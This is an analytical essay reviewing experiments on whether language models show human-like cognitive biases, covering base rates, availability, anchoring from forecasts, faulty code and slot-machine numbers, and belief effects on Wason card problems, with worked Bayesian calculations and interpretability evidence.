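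At least 52 of the 72 Negative answers were wrong, because only 20 prompts came from Negative sentences. But a sound reasoner who expected the usual mixture of sentences would also have made many such errors. Negative sentences are about 17 times as common as Mechanism sentences in the data, so by Bayes' rule, Mechanism is the more likely label only if a phrase like "competes with" is more than 17 times as common in Mechanism sentences as in Negative ones. For Int, the phrase would have to be 142 times as common. Guessing uniformly would have got 20 of the 100 prompts right on average, the same as always answering Negative.

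A better test would use the training data to estimate how often the remaining phrases occur with each label, calculate the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and compare them with the model's answers.

Base rates explain another of Lin and Ng's experiments less well. They trained the model on 2,000 examples from each class, repeating some sentences to reach that number. Negative was no longer the most common label in training, but it was still the most frequent wrong answer for sentences about effects, mechanisms and advice. Lin and Ng suggest this is because Negative sentences are more varied, which could also make the errors reasonable. If an unusual phrase occurs in 3% of Negative sentences and 1% of Effect sentences, seeing it triples the odds of Negative over Effect, even when both labels are equally common. But Lin and Ng did not test whether the model had weighed such evidence correctly.

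Calling doubtful sentences Negative could still be a bad policy in medicine. Suppose missing an interaction is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. A system should then flag any sentence that has more than a 1 in 11 chance of describing an interaction. Interactions make up 14.8% of the data, so it should flag any sentence it knows nothing else about. This is a reason to change how the system turns probabilities into labels, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong.

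### When the prompt settles the question

Base rates are a weaker defence when the prompt contains decisive evidence. Jones and Steinhardt tested this by asking Codex, an early code-writing model, for short functions that combined two arithmetical operations. Some prompts asked it to transform each input first, for example to sum the squares of the inputs, while others reversed the order and asked it to square the sum. For inputs of 2 and 3, the sum of the squares is 13 and the square of the sum is 25.

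Jones and Steinhardt expected the first order to be more common in Codex's training code because programmers use it to calculate distances and variances. Codex got 50% of the functions in that order right, but only 17% of those in the reverse order. When it got the reverse order wrong, it wrote the function for the more familiar order 75% of the time. In one case it correctly named the function "square_sum" but squared the inputs before adding them.

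There were only 12 combinations of operations, so the drop was from six correct answers to two. Jones and Steinhardt did not measure how common each order was in the training data. Since Codex failed on half of the supposedly familiar functions, it may simply have been bad at following instructions about order. A model that misreads "the square of the sum" is quite likely to produce the sum of the squares, whichever is more common.

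If frequency was the cause, Codex misused what it had learned. Knowing which function programmers usually want helps when a request is ambiguous, but these requests were clear. If the familiar order is ten times as common as the other, and programmers describe the order wrongly in 2% of cases, a description that asks for the unfamiliar order still has an 83% chance of being right. More than 9% of descriptions would have to be wrong before the familiar order became the better guess. Descriptions in some careless code online may be wrong that often, so these answers, like the copied lines from irrelevant functions, are easier to defend as predictions of text than as replies to a request.

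More recent models sometimes make a similar mistake. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions that asked them to choose between two scientists. But every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what the famous-names experiment might lead us to expect. The GPT model in its "high" setting had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. For the Claude model in its "low" setting, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%. Models probably know more about famous scientists and can rule them out more easily.

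The paper instead attributes the errors to specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, an institution or a field, which can override the detail in the question that determines the answer. Such an association is relevant evidence, and a model with no other evidence would be right to use it. But it should not outweigh a detail that rules the candidate out, so these errors are much harder to defend than a Negative label on an uninformative sentence.

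### One recent example

Other experiments put the memorable example in the prompt. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg and colleagues asked 20 models from 2023 and 2024 to imagine being managers and estimate the probability of an outcome. They then asked again after adding a recent example of that outcome. In most of their tests, the score is the change in the answer divided by the larger of the two answers, so a move from 60% to 70% scores 0.14. On the availability test, GPT-4o's average score was 0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1.

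They call this an availability effect because the example stands in for an event that is easy to recall. But the example also adds information that a reasonable person might learn from. Suppose a manager knows nothing about a type of project and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Hearing of one success should raise the manager's estimate for the next project from 50% to 67%, which would score 0.25. A manager who had already seen ten successes and ten failures should move only from 50% to 52%, which would score 0.04. GPT-4o's average score lies between these, so it could be too large, too small or about right, depending on the model's prior knowledge.

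It also matters how the example got into the prompt. If someone picked a recent project at random and it succeeded, that is evidence about the success rate. A success that someone went looking for is almost no evidence, because they could have found one whether successes were common or rare. Researchers could tell the model how the example was chosen and check whether its estimate moves less in the second case.

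Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, asked GPT-3.5 to weigh an anecdote against better evidence. It had to choose between two phones. Phone B was cheaper and had slightly higher expert ratings, but the boss's brother had bought one and it had broken within a week. GPT-3.5 chose phone A in all 20 trials, and 14 of 20 human participants also chose phone A. When asked for its reasons, the model mentioned the price and the ratings but called phone B the riskier choice.

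The anecdote was relevant. Suppose 1% of phones of a good model break in the first week and 5% of a bad model, and the experts' ratings leave a 10% chance that phone B is a bad model. One broken phone raises that chance to 36%. But the probability that a new phone B will break in the first week rises only from 1.4% to 2.4%, and a modest discount could easily make up for that. On assumptions like these, choosing phone A gives the anecdote too much weight. But the prompt didn't include the size of the discount, so a very cautious buyer could defend the choice.

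The difference between 20 and 14 also doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was more strongly influenced than people. A model with a slight preference for phone A could choose it every time, while people with stronger but more varied opinions would split between the two phones. Varying the number of broken phones or the size of the discount would show how much weight the model gave to each.

### Words that models recognise but cannot produce

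In the famous-names experiment, people had heard all 39 names but could recall only some. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found a similar gap between what language models have learned and what they can produce. They asked six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to name 2,406 English and Chinese words from their definitions. They counted a failure only if a model missed the word in all 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones.

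The models could usually pick out the missing word from four options. Among failures with a clear result on this test, the models recognised the word about 11 times as often as they failed to in English, and 5 times as often in Chinese. But a model can sometimes choose correctly by working out which option best fits the definition, even if it had never connected the two. When Xia and colleagues removed the right answer, the models chose the most plausible wrong one in 28% to 41% of cases.

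They therefore also tested whether a hint would help the models produce the word themselves. For each failed word, they either let the model try again 20 times without a hint, told it the correct first letter (or the first character in Chinese), or told it a wrong one:

| Hint | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
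| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

For example, when given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. When also given the first letter, *u*, it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. The models almost never produced invented words when given the first letters of those words, so their correct answers seem to have come from words they had already learned. Xia and colleagues could not tell whether the models retrieved the word directly or searched for a learned word that fitted both the definition and the letter.

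A model's answers are therefore an incomplete sample of the information it has learned. If a model estimated how common something was by listing examples and counting them, it would undercount whatever it had difficulty producing. People made this mistake with the less famous names. Xia and colleagues did not ask for such estimates, so their experiment shows how an availability bias could arise in a model, but not that one does. Failing to name a word also differs from misusing evidence, because the model had learned useful information and didn't retrieve it, whereas in the phone experiment all the information was in the prompt.

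The study also bears on subjective availability. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can usually tell that they know it, but the models' reports were much less informative. After a failure, a model could report either that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or that it didn't know the word. The odds of it reporting that it knew the word were about the same whether or not it could recognise the word later (odds ratio 1.06, uncertainty range 0.75 to 1.50). The models' confidence ratings, written before they tried, predicted success no better than chance.

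Four signals that the researchers calculated from the models did better, including how much a model's answers varied between attempts and the probability it gave to its own answer being correct. The four signals distinguished successes from failures with scores between 0.52 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two were available before the model had written anything. None reliably showed whether the model would recognise a word it had failed to produce.

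A signal that retrieval has succeeded or failed could affect a model's judgments the way a feeling of ease affects people's. To test this, researchers would have to change the signal while keeping the retrieved examples the same, and see whether the model's frequency estimates changed. Xia and colleagues do not claim that models experience anything when retrieval succeeds or fails.

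## Anchoring: when moving towards a given value is an error

To estimate when George Washington first became president, many people start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and count forwards. The typical estimate is about 1786.5, and the right answer is 1789. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad uses this example to introduce anchoring, a word that psychologists have applied to several things. The estimate's shift towards 1776 is an anchoring effect. Anyone who reached the estimate by starting at 1776 and moving forwards in steps used anchoring-and-adjustment. They showed an anchoring bias only if 1776 influenced them more than it should have.

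An anchoring effect, a bias and adjustment from a starting point can occur separately. Someone who hears a good estimate and revises a poor guess towards it shows an anchoring effect but no bias. Someone else might give a random number too much weight without treating it as a starting point, which would be a bias without adjustment.

### Starting from a known value

Tversky and Kahneman thought adjustment explained the results of their wheel-of-fortune experiment. According to Thorstad, researchers then spent two decades trying to trace the steps in people's thinking and found no sign of adjustment in this or other early experiments.

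In 2001, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich separated the anchors that people think of themselves from those that an experimenter provides. Participants who answered questions like the one about Washington often described starting from a value they knew to be wrong and moving away from it, but they rarely described doing so when the experimenter had supplied the number. In 2006, Epley and Gilovich argued that people usually stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who starts from 1776 and finds any year from 1786 to 1794 plausible will therefore stop near 1786, although the middle of that range is 1790.

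Thorstad concludes that genuine adjustment is very rare and that a number from a wheel doesn't usually trigger it. This may be slightly overstated. In 2010, Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found that people motivated to be accurate also moved further from anchors the experimenter provided, as long as they knew which direction to move.

On the resource-rational view, which Falk Lieder and colleagues applied to adjustment in 2018, stopping early can be sensible. In their model, each adjustment takes time and tends to remove less error than the one before. Suppose that someone who thought for long enough would arrive at 1789, that each adjustment removes a third of the remaining error, and that making an adjustment is only worth the effort if it removes at least one year of error:

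| Adjustment | Error removed (years) | Error remaining (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

This person should stop after four adjustments, at about 1786.4. (In Lieder's model the adjustments are partly random, so only the average error shrinks in this way.) The estimate is still too close to 1776 given what the person knows, but improving it would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth.

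The model justifies stopping early, but not every starting point. It is reasonable to start from 1776 because Washington must have become president some time after independence, but there is no such reason to start from a number on a wheel.

### When the anchor is evidence

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents and students to value a house after touring it and reading an information pack. They gave different participants different listing prices, and higher prices led to higher valuations. Kahneman later put the anchoring index, which measures the weight given to the anchor, at 41% for the agents and 48% for the students.

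Thorstad sees nothing wrong with this, because listing prices carry information about what a house is worth. A weight of 41% would be right if the typical error in listing prices were about 1.2 times the typical error in an agent's own judgment. The participants also had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had changed the price. To call their valuations biased, we would need to know how accurate listing prices and agents' own judgments usually are.

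Thorstad points out that psychologists' definitions of anchoring require some misuse of the anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman defined an anchor as an arbitrary value, and a later review by Adrian Furnham and Hua Chu Boo defined the anchoring effect as a disproportionate influence. A listing price isn't arbitrary, and nobody has shown that its influence was disproportionate.

### Faulty code as an anchor

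Jones and Steinhardt looked for anchoring in the code-writing models Codex and CodeGen. In their experiment on framing, they had put an unrelated function in front of each programming problem. This time they used a faulty attempt at the same problem, which they called an anchor function. It had three parts:

- the name and inputs of the function that the problem asked for
- the first few lines of a correct solution (between zero and eight)
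- some lines that made the function wrong

In one version, the faulty lines printed each input in turn. In the other, they converted the inputs to text, joined them and returned the result. After the anchor function, the prompt gave the original problem, with its description and examples, and repeated the correct lines. The model had to write the rest.

One problem required a sorted list of the elements common to two lists. The anchor function began correctly and then printed both lists. Codex reused the anchor function's loop, but inside the loop it checked for elements and collected them, as a correct solution would.

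The models often reused lines from the anchor functions. When the prompt included at least one correct line, Codex reused the opening of the loop in 32% to 61% of its solutions and the print statement in 26% to 44%. In the other version, Codex reused the faulty return line in 26% to 46% of solutions, and CodeGen did so in 13% to 79%. The anchor functions also made both models less accurate. Copying the whole function explains only part of the drop in accuracy, since Codex reproduced the entire joining function in just 7% to 12% of cases. Renaming the anchor function made almost no difference.

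Reusing a line was not always a mistake, however. Between 3% and 11% of all Codex's outputs were correct solutions that contained the loop.

### Was the borrowing unreasonable?

Thorstad makes three objections to calling this an anchoring bias. One is that Jones and Steinhardt had no evidence of adjustment, and the hybrid solutions don't show it. Codex may have started from the faulty function and partly corrected it, but it may equally have predicted each new line from similar code in the prompt.

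He also objects that the anchor functions were relevant, since most contained part of a correct solution. Using relevant information is a bias only if the model relies on it too much, and Jones and Steinhardt did not try to show that.

This is correct, but the prompt repeated the correct lines just before the point where the model had to continue, so the only new code in the anchor function was the faulty part. The matching lines could still make the faulty part more credible, because they suggest that its author knew how to begin. But the problem's examples showed what the function should return, and a function that only prints its inputs returns nothing. The argument that Codex relied on the anchor too much is therefore stronger than Thorstad allows, though it remains incomplete without a measure of how much reliance was justified.

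Thorstad's remaining objection would apply even if the anchors had been irrelevant. Codex and CodeGen were trained on little code written to mislead them, so it was reasonable for them to treat whatever is in a prompt as being there for a reason. He compares this to his readers' trust that he has not lied about the studies he describes.

### Prompts with honest mistakes

An honest prompt can still contain errors. Programmers often give a model broken code to fix. A coding agent may read its own failed attempts before trying again, and a student may include a wrong answer and ask what the mistake was. Nobody is trying to mislead the model in these cases, and the errors are highly relevant, but copying them would defeat the purpose of the request. Thorstad mentions that models may have seen natural human errors in training, but his argument concerns manipulation.

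How far a model should rely on a draft also depends on how well it would do alone. Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without an anchor function. If it couldn't tell good drafts from bad ones and had to follow either all of them or none, following them would be better as long as more than 32.9% were correct. For a model that can solve 95% of the problems alone, more than 95% of the drafts would have to be correct. The presumption of relevance was therefore a better excuse for anchoring in Codex than it would be in a current model. It excuses neither model when the user has asked for a bug to be fixed, because the user has already said that the draft is wrong.

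Jones and Steinhardt used only faulty drafts, so we can't tell from their results whether the models' tendency would have helped in ordinary programming. To find out, researchers could mix correct and faulty drafts in realistic proportions and sometimes ask the model to find a mistake.

### Forecasts as anchors

Most later experiments used numbers. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun took 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like temperatures and share prices. Each prompt contained one fact and either a low or a high hint. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

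The hints were mostly useful evidence. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 p.m. The prompt gave the temperature at that time the previous Sunday, 68°F, and a prediction of either 60°F or 76°F from someone at Play the Future. The two predictions were 16 degrees apart and GPT-4's average answers were 12.7 degrees apart, so it gave the prediction a weight of about 0.79. If the previous Sunday's temperature is typically off by 8 degrees and the forecaster by 4, the justified weight is 0.80.

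Other hints are harder to assess. For a question about Tesla's share price the following Tuesday, the prompt gave the price at 1 p.m. the previous Tuesday and either the lowest or the highest price from that day. GPT-4's answers to the two versions differed by $4.20, about a quarter of the gap between the two hints. This difference could be reasonable, because the low could have come after 1 p.m., which would make it more recent evidence of the share's value. But a day's lowest price is bound to be below its typical price, so the difference might still be too large.

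Lou and Sun describe eight of the questions as having an irrelevant hint, but they mean the fact that appeared in every version, not the anchor. One of these questions asked how many upvotes a Reddit post would get. The supposedly irrelevant fact was the number of subscribers to that section of the site. The anchors were the lowest and highest numbers of upvotes for the last ten posts, which are excellent evidence for the answer.

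For the 12 questions with forecasts, Lou and Sun added an instruction to ignore the forecaster's answer. The differences they report imply that GPT-4's average weight on the forecast was 0.88 without the instruction and 0.89 with it, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.78 to 0.88. The models could no longer presume that the user wanted them to use the forecast, so relying on it was a failure to follow instructions. Their estimates weren't necessarily worse, because the forecasts may have been accurate.

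In another test, GPT-4 received both forecasts at once. When one was higher than its original answer and the other lower, it mostly returned to that answer, for example giving 68.5°F for Ottawa. When both were higher or both were lower, its answer usually stayed well away from the original. Lou and Sun treat the remaining difference as bias, but anyone who hears two forecasts higher than their own should probably raise their estimate.

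### Numbers from a slot machine

A number unrelated to the question makes a much better test. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models with both kinds of anchor. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for an estimate. For another 40, they put a sentence about a slot machine before the question. In one prompt, they mentioned that the machine had stopped on 114 and then asked how much a pelican weighs.

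They asked each question 100 times per condition. A slot-machine question counted as anchored if the answers with and without the sentence differed significantly and by more than 20% on average. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Average index after a higher-or-lower question | Slot-machine questions counted as anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 35.0% |
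| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 0.32 | 5.0% |

The larger models were much better at disregarding the slot machine's number than at disregarding the number in a higher-or-lower question. We would expect this if they treated the number in the question as a possible hint.

The slot-machine figures may overstate anchoring in the smallest models. Huang and colleagues averaged the size of the differences between answers, ignoring direction, so a shift away from the anchor counted too. If a model's answers vary a lot, they will differ even without an anchor. The significance test should exclude pure noise, but a small real shift combined with a lot of noise could meet both conditions.

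Owusu and colleagues made a more careful comparison in their study of Qwen and Llama models. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. The prompt began with the number on which a slot machine had stopped. In the control version, they replaced this number with a string of Xs of the same length and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They also shuffled the options 20 times, because models can favour particular letters or positions.

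The reported average shifts correspond to an anchoring index of roughly 0.25 for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 0.34 for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the index was only about 0.08 and 0.09. On a question with options ranging from 15 to 49 days, an index of 0.34 means that the average answer differed by almost 12 days depending on a slot machine's result, a difference that no prior about the quantity can justify.

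The six small models that Valencia-Clavijo tested shifted their answers less than people do. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median difference was 7.2 percentage points, an index of 0.13, compared with 20 points in the original experiment on people. He told the models that the number came from a spinner, a wheel or a game in only three of his five questions, and in all five he also asked whether the answer was higher or lower than that number. A reader could therefore have taken some of the anchors as hints. The shifts generally remained when he used other pairs of numbers 55 points apart, so the models were not just repeating what they had learned about 10 and 65.

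None of these models is among today's best. The stronger models resisted Jhang's random numbers, even though he took 30 of his 50 questions from Huang and colleagues' set and also asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the number. Qwen3-8B, the small model that followed those numbers closely, answered without a reasoning mode.

### Confidence

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) examined why irrelevant numbers affect some answers more than others. They compared several versions of Llama and Qwen models and found that the more confident a model was, the less the anchor moved it. Confidently wrong answers moved as little as confidently right ones. Fine-tuning changed how strongly anchoring depended on confidence.

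This resembles good reasoning, because someone who is already sure of an answer should give less weight to a new report. But an irrelevant number should get no weight, however unsure the reasoner is. The pattern makes sense if the models combined the number with what they knew in roughly the right way but were wrong to treat it as evidence.

Suppose that seeing a number on a slot machine triples the odds a model gives to the matching answer. A model that had given that answer a 5% chance would then give it about 14%, while one that had given it 40% would give it 67%. The same error moves the second model, which was less sure that the answer was wrong, by about three times as many percentage points. A model could behave like this without assessing the number's reliability, since adding a fixed amount to an option's internal score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor.

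The finding also means that a model could do well on a test with random numbers merely because it was overconfident.

### Reasoning models in negotiations

If anchoring comes from stopping too soon, models that reason for longer should show less of it. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated negotiations. Two models, each with a target price, played the buyer and seller of an item from a set of 161 online listings. In the baseline condition, neither received advice about tactics. In the second, the prompt told the seller to open above its target price. In the third, the prompt also warned the buyer that the seller was doing this.

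They measured how well the buyer did on a scale where 0 means paying an assumed maximum price and 1 means paying the buyer's target price. The table shows how far the buyer's average score fell below the baseline:

| Buyer | Fall after a high opening offer | Fall when the prompt warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
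| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

In one negotiation, where the seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530, a fall of 0.38 would be worth about $270. The two agreed on $2,150 in the baseline, when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. This holds for QwQ compared with Qwen2.5, and the two are fairly well matched because QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o unless the prompt warned it about the anchoring tactic.

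A seller's opening offer is also informative, because sellers who ask for more are often unwilling to accept much less. A buyer who doesn't know the offer is a tactic therefore has some reason to offer more. The condition with the warning is a better test, because the buyer knows the opening offer reveals little. Even there, the instruction could have made the seller bargain harder throughout, so the buyer's judgment may not fully explain the higher price.

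Buyers often gave higher satisfaction ratings after paying more. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 pairs of negotiations between GPT-4o models, and in 32 pairs the buyer was more satisfied after the high opening offer. The buyer may have interpreted the larger discount as a success, as human buyers sometimes do.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In Huang and colleagues' study, the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring, but they also differed from the others in size and training. The study also asked two non-reasoning models to set out a standard for their answer before giving it. This halved the share of higher-or-lower questions that showed anchoring for Llama-3.1-8B, from 38.3% to 19.0%. But with slot-machine numbers, the share rose slightly for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B. Writing more before answering doesn't help if the extra text lets the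 irrelevant number influence the answer again.

### Which anchors were uninformative?

These experiments support different conclusions because many of them used anchors that a sensible reader would take into account:

| Study | Anchor | Uninformative? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Steinhardt | Faulty attempt at the same problem | No |
| Lou and Sun | Recent facts and forecasts | No |
| Takenami and colleagues | Seller's opening offer | No, unless the prompt warned the buyer |
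| Huang and colleagues, higher-or-lower questions | Number with no stated source | Unclear |
| Wu and colleagues | Number with no source in the example they give | Unclear |
| Valencia-Clavijo | Number from a spinner, wheel or game in three of five questions | Partly |
| Huang and colleagues, slot-machine questions | Number from a slot machine | Yes |
| Owusu and colleagues | Number from a slot machine | Yes |
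| Owusu and Feldman | Irrelevant number | Yes |
| Jhang, random condition | Output of an unrelated random-number generator | Yes |

Even when the number comes from a slot machine, a reader might wonder why the prompt mentions it. Jhang describes the generator as unrelated, which leaves less reason to wonder. In the other experiments with uninformative anchors, Thorstad's presumption of relevance might explain why a model considered the number at all. But it can't justify treating the number as evidence about pelicans once the prompt has said where the number came from.

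### What happens inside the model

Thorstad asks for evidence about a model's process before anyone claims that it adjusts from an anchor. Researchers have since used two related methods to study how anchors affect models internally. In activation patching, they run a model normally, run it again on corrupted input, and then restore the values from the normal run at one place inside the model. If this brings back the original answer, that place carried information the answer depended on. Attribution patching estimates the results of many such swaps without performing each one.

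Huang and colleagues applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mostly in the first half of the model's layers, and generally no more than the words naming the question's subject. The model's own reply to the higher-or-lower question had almost no effect. We would expect a larger effect if the model used that reply to decide which way to adjust, but ten questions are too few to rule out that it does.

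In their June 2026 study, Owusu and colleagues used attribution patching to find the connections through which the slot machine's number affected the answer. They measured the gap between the model's internal scores for the correct option and for the anchor:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

A smaller m means that the anchor has become more competitive. After ranking the connections by their estimated influence on m, they kept the values of the top-ranked ones from the control prompt and replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt. They then calculated how much of the anchor's effect this had undone:

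share recovered = (m with the selected connections kept − m with none kept) / (m with all kept − m with none kept)

For example, suppose m is 4 for the control prompt and 1 for the anchored prompt. If keeping a small set of connections gives an m of 3.7, that set recovers 2.7 points of the 3-point difference, or 90%.

Owusu and colleagues tested sets of connections of different sizes and combined the results into one score, which is close to 1 when a few connections recover most of the effect. Their best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Selecting whole components of the model instead of the connections between them scored at most 0.71. The anchor's influence is therefore easier to trace to particular connections than to a few components.

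Low and high anchors worked through mostly the same connections in the model. When Owusu and colleagues selected the top 5% of connections for each, about two-thirds were the same, and those selected for one direction worked almost as well for the other. The connections were mostly in the middle and later layers of Qwen models but in earlier layers of Llama models, so Huang and colleagues' finding that anchoring is "shallow" may not apply beyond Llama.

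Since the number came from a slot machine, it should not have influenced the answer through these connections. But this influence isn't evidence of anchoring-and-adjustment. A model that adjusted would first represent something close to the anchor as its provisional answer and then move away from it. Owusu and colleagues compared the scores of two options at the end of the calculation. Those scores would look the same whether the model had adjusted from the anchor, blended it with its own estimate, or simply made the anchor's option more likely. To detect adjustment, researchers would need to decode the model's provisional estimate at successive layers, or after successive steps of written reasoning, and check whether it started near the anchor. They could also check whether the final answers clustered at the edge of the plausible range nearer the anchor, as Epley and Gilovich's account predicts.

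Valencia-Clavijo's attribution scores are weaker evidence of a process. He averaged the anchor's effect on the log-probability over all 101 possible answers, so an anchor that made every percentage equally more likely would raise the average without favouring any answer. This may help explain why one of his models, GPT-Neo-125M, often shifted towards the higher anchor while its average attribution fell. He states that the method doesn't identify the model's internal mechanisms.

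### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu and colleagues present a theorem that an estimate always carries some information about an earlier anchor. This would not show that the anchor's influence is excessive, and the proof has several gaps.

Attention is the mechanism by which a model's calculation at one word draws on earlier words. Wu and colleagues assume that the model gives at least some attention to the anchor when it processes the question. The anchor then contributes to the model's internal state, and they conclude that the estimate must depend on the anchor too. But information about the anchor can be lost between the internal state and the answer. Later layers may cancel out the anchor's contribution, or it may change the probabilities slightly without changing which answer is most likely. So even if the internal state must contain some minimum amount of information about the anchor,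 the answer may contain less.

Hints sometimes have no effect on real models' answers. On one of Lou and Sun's questions, hints that were 10 units apart made no difference to GPT-4's average answer. Bose also found a median index of 0 on general-knowledge questions.

The theorem also doesn't establish anchoring bias as Wu and colleagues define it. Their definition requires the average estimate to rise when an irrelevant anchor rises. An estimate could carry information about the anchor because it fell as the anchor rose, or because it became more variable.

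The proof requires only that the anchor can affect the calculation, which is true of any system that can learn from a number in its prompt. The argument therefore also applies to systems that don't process text strictly in order. A model that could look both forwards and backwards would give some attention to the anchor, and so would a person who read the whole page before answering. Good training can still make the effect of a random number very small while leaving the model able to use a reliable report.

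An anchor's position may still affect how much influence it has. Wu and colleagues placed anchors at eight different positions in a short passage and tested 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Earlier anchors had more influence than later ones, and a curve based on their theory fitted the average results well. The curve predicted an anchoring rate of 40.1% for Mistral-Large, which they had left out of the fit, and the observed rate was 38.4%. This is reasonable evidence that an anchor's position matters in models of that generation. If the same number deserves the same weight wherever it appears, at least some of those answers gave it the wrong weight.

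## Logic problems: when belief affects judgments of validity

A defender of anchoring can argue that the number in the prompt was informative. This defense is harder to make when beliefs affect answers to logic problems, because the prompt contains everything needed for the official answer. That answer depends only on the problem's form, so the reasoner's beliefs should make no difference. Thorstad's *Cognitive bias in large language models* uses the term "knowledge effect" for cases where they do, in people or in models. Psychologists long treated such effects as errors, but some now think people are sensibly answering a different question from the one logicians have in mind.

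### Four cards

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a kind of puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, suppose four cards each have an ace or a king on one side and a two or a seven on the other. The visible sides show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the rule is "If one side shows an ace, the other shows a two." The standard answer is to turn over the ace and the seven, because only an ace paired with a seven breaks the rule. Turning over the two can't reveal a violation, since the rule allows a king to be paired with a two as well.

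Fewer than 10% of people give the standard answer. Most choose the ace, but they are much more likely to also choose the two than the seven. If we write the rule as "if p, then q", the ace is the p card, the king is not-p, the two is q and the seven is not-q. People tend to choose p and q, although the logically correct choice is p and not-q.

### Choosing cards for information

In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this choice is reasonable. On their account, people are trying to learn whether p and q go together in general, rather than to find a violation, so they choose the cards they expect to be most informative.

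The simplest version has two hypotheses: either q always follows p, or q is independent of p. Suppose that they are equally likely, that P(p) is 0.1, and that q appears with 10% of not-p cards. Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty in bits. If the two hypotheses have probabilities A and B, then:

uncertainty = −A × log₂(A) − B × log₂(B)

The uncertainty is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when one hypothesis is certain. Suppose we start at even odds and turn over the p card. The back is certain to show q if q always follows p, but has a 10% chance of showing q if the two are independent. Finding a q therefore makes the first hypothesis ten times as likely as the second, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Finding anything else refutes the first hypothesis and leaves no uncertainty. Since a q will turn up 55% of the time, the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44, or 0.24 bits, and the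 expected gain is 0.76 bits.

The same calculation for the other cards gives the middle column below. The last column shows what happens if both 10% figures are changed to 50%:

| Card | Expected gain, p and q rare (10%) | Expected gain, p and q common (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| q | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| not-q | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| not-p | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When p and q are rare, the best two cards to turn over are p and q, the ones people usually pick. The not-q card could refute the rule, but even if the rule is false, there is only a 10% chance of a p on its back. The q card is more useful because its back shows a p 53% of the time if the rule is true and 10% of the time if it isn't.

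The account depends heavily on this rarity. If both figures are 20%, the not-q card is already slightly more informative than the q card, and at 50% the best cards to choose under the account are the same as under logic. Playing cards fit the assumption well, since only one value in thirteen is an ace. One of Wason's original rules, that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side, fits less well. If a fifth of letters are vowels and half of numbers are even, the not-q card is worth about 0.10 bits and the q card only 0.02, so people who chose q were not using those frequencies.

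Oaksford and Chater can reply that people treat most properties as rare by default because most properties are rare in everyday life. That would excuse the habit more than the particular choice. As evidence for the account, Thorstad also cites its success in explaining how people's choices changed when experimenters varied the probabilities directly.

### Did Chinchilla choose cards this way?

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) gave card problems to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Some rules were realistic, such as one requiring passengers who leave the US to have shown a passport. Others were arbitrary, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions, and others used made-up words. The model had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be correct one time in six. It was fairly accurate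 on the realistic rules but no better than chance on the arbitrary and made-up ones.

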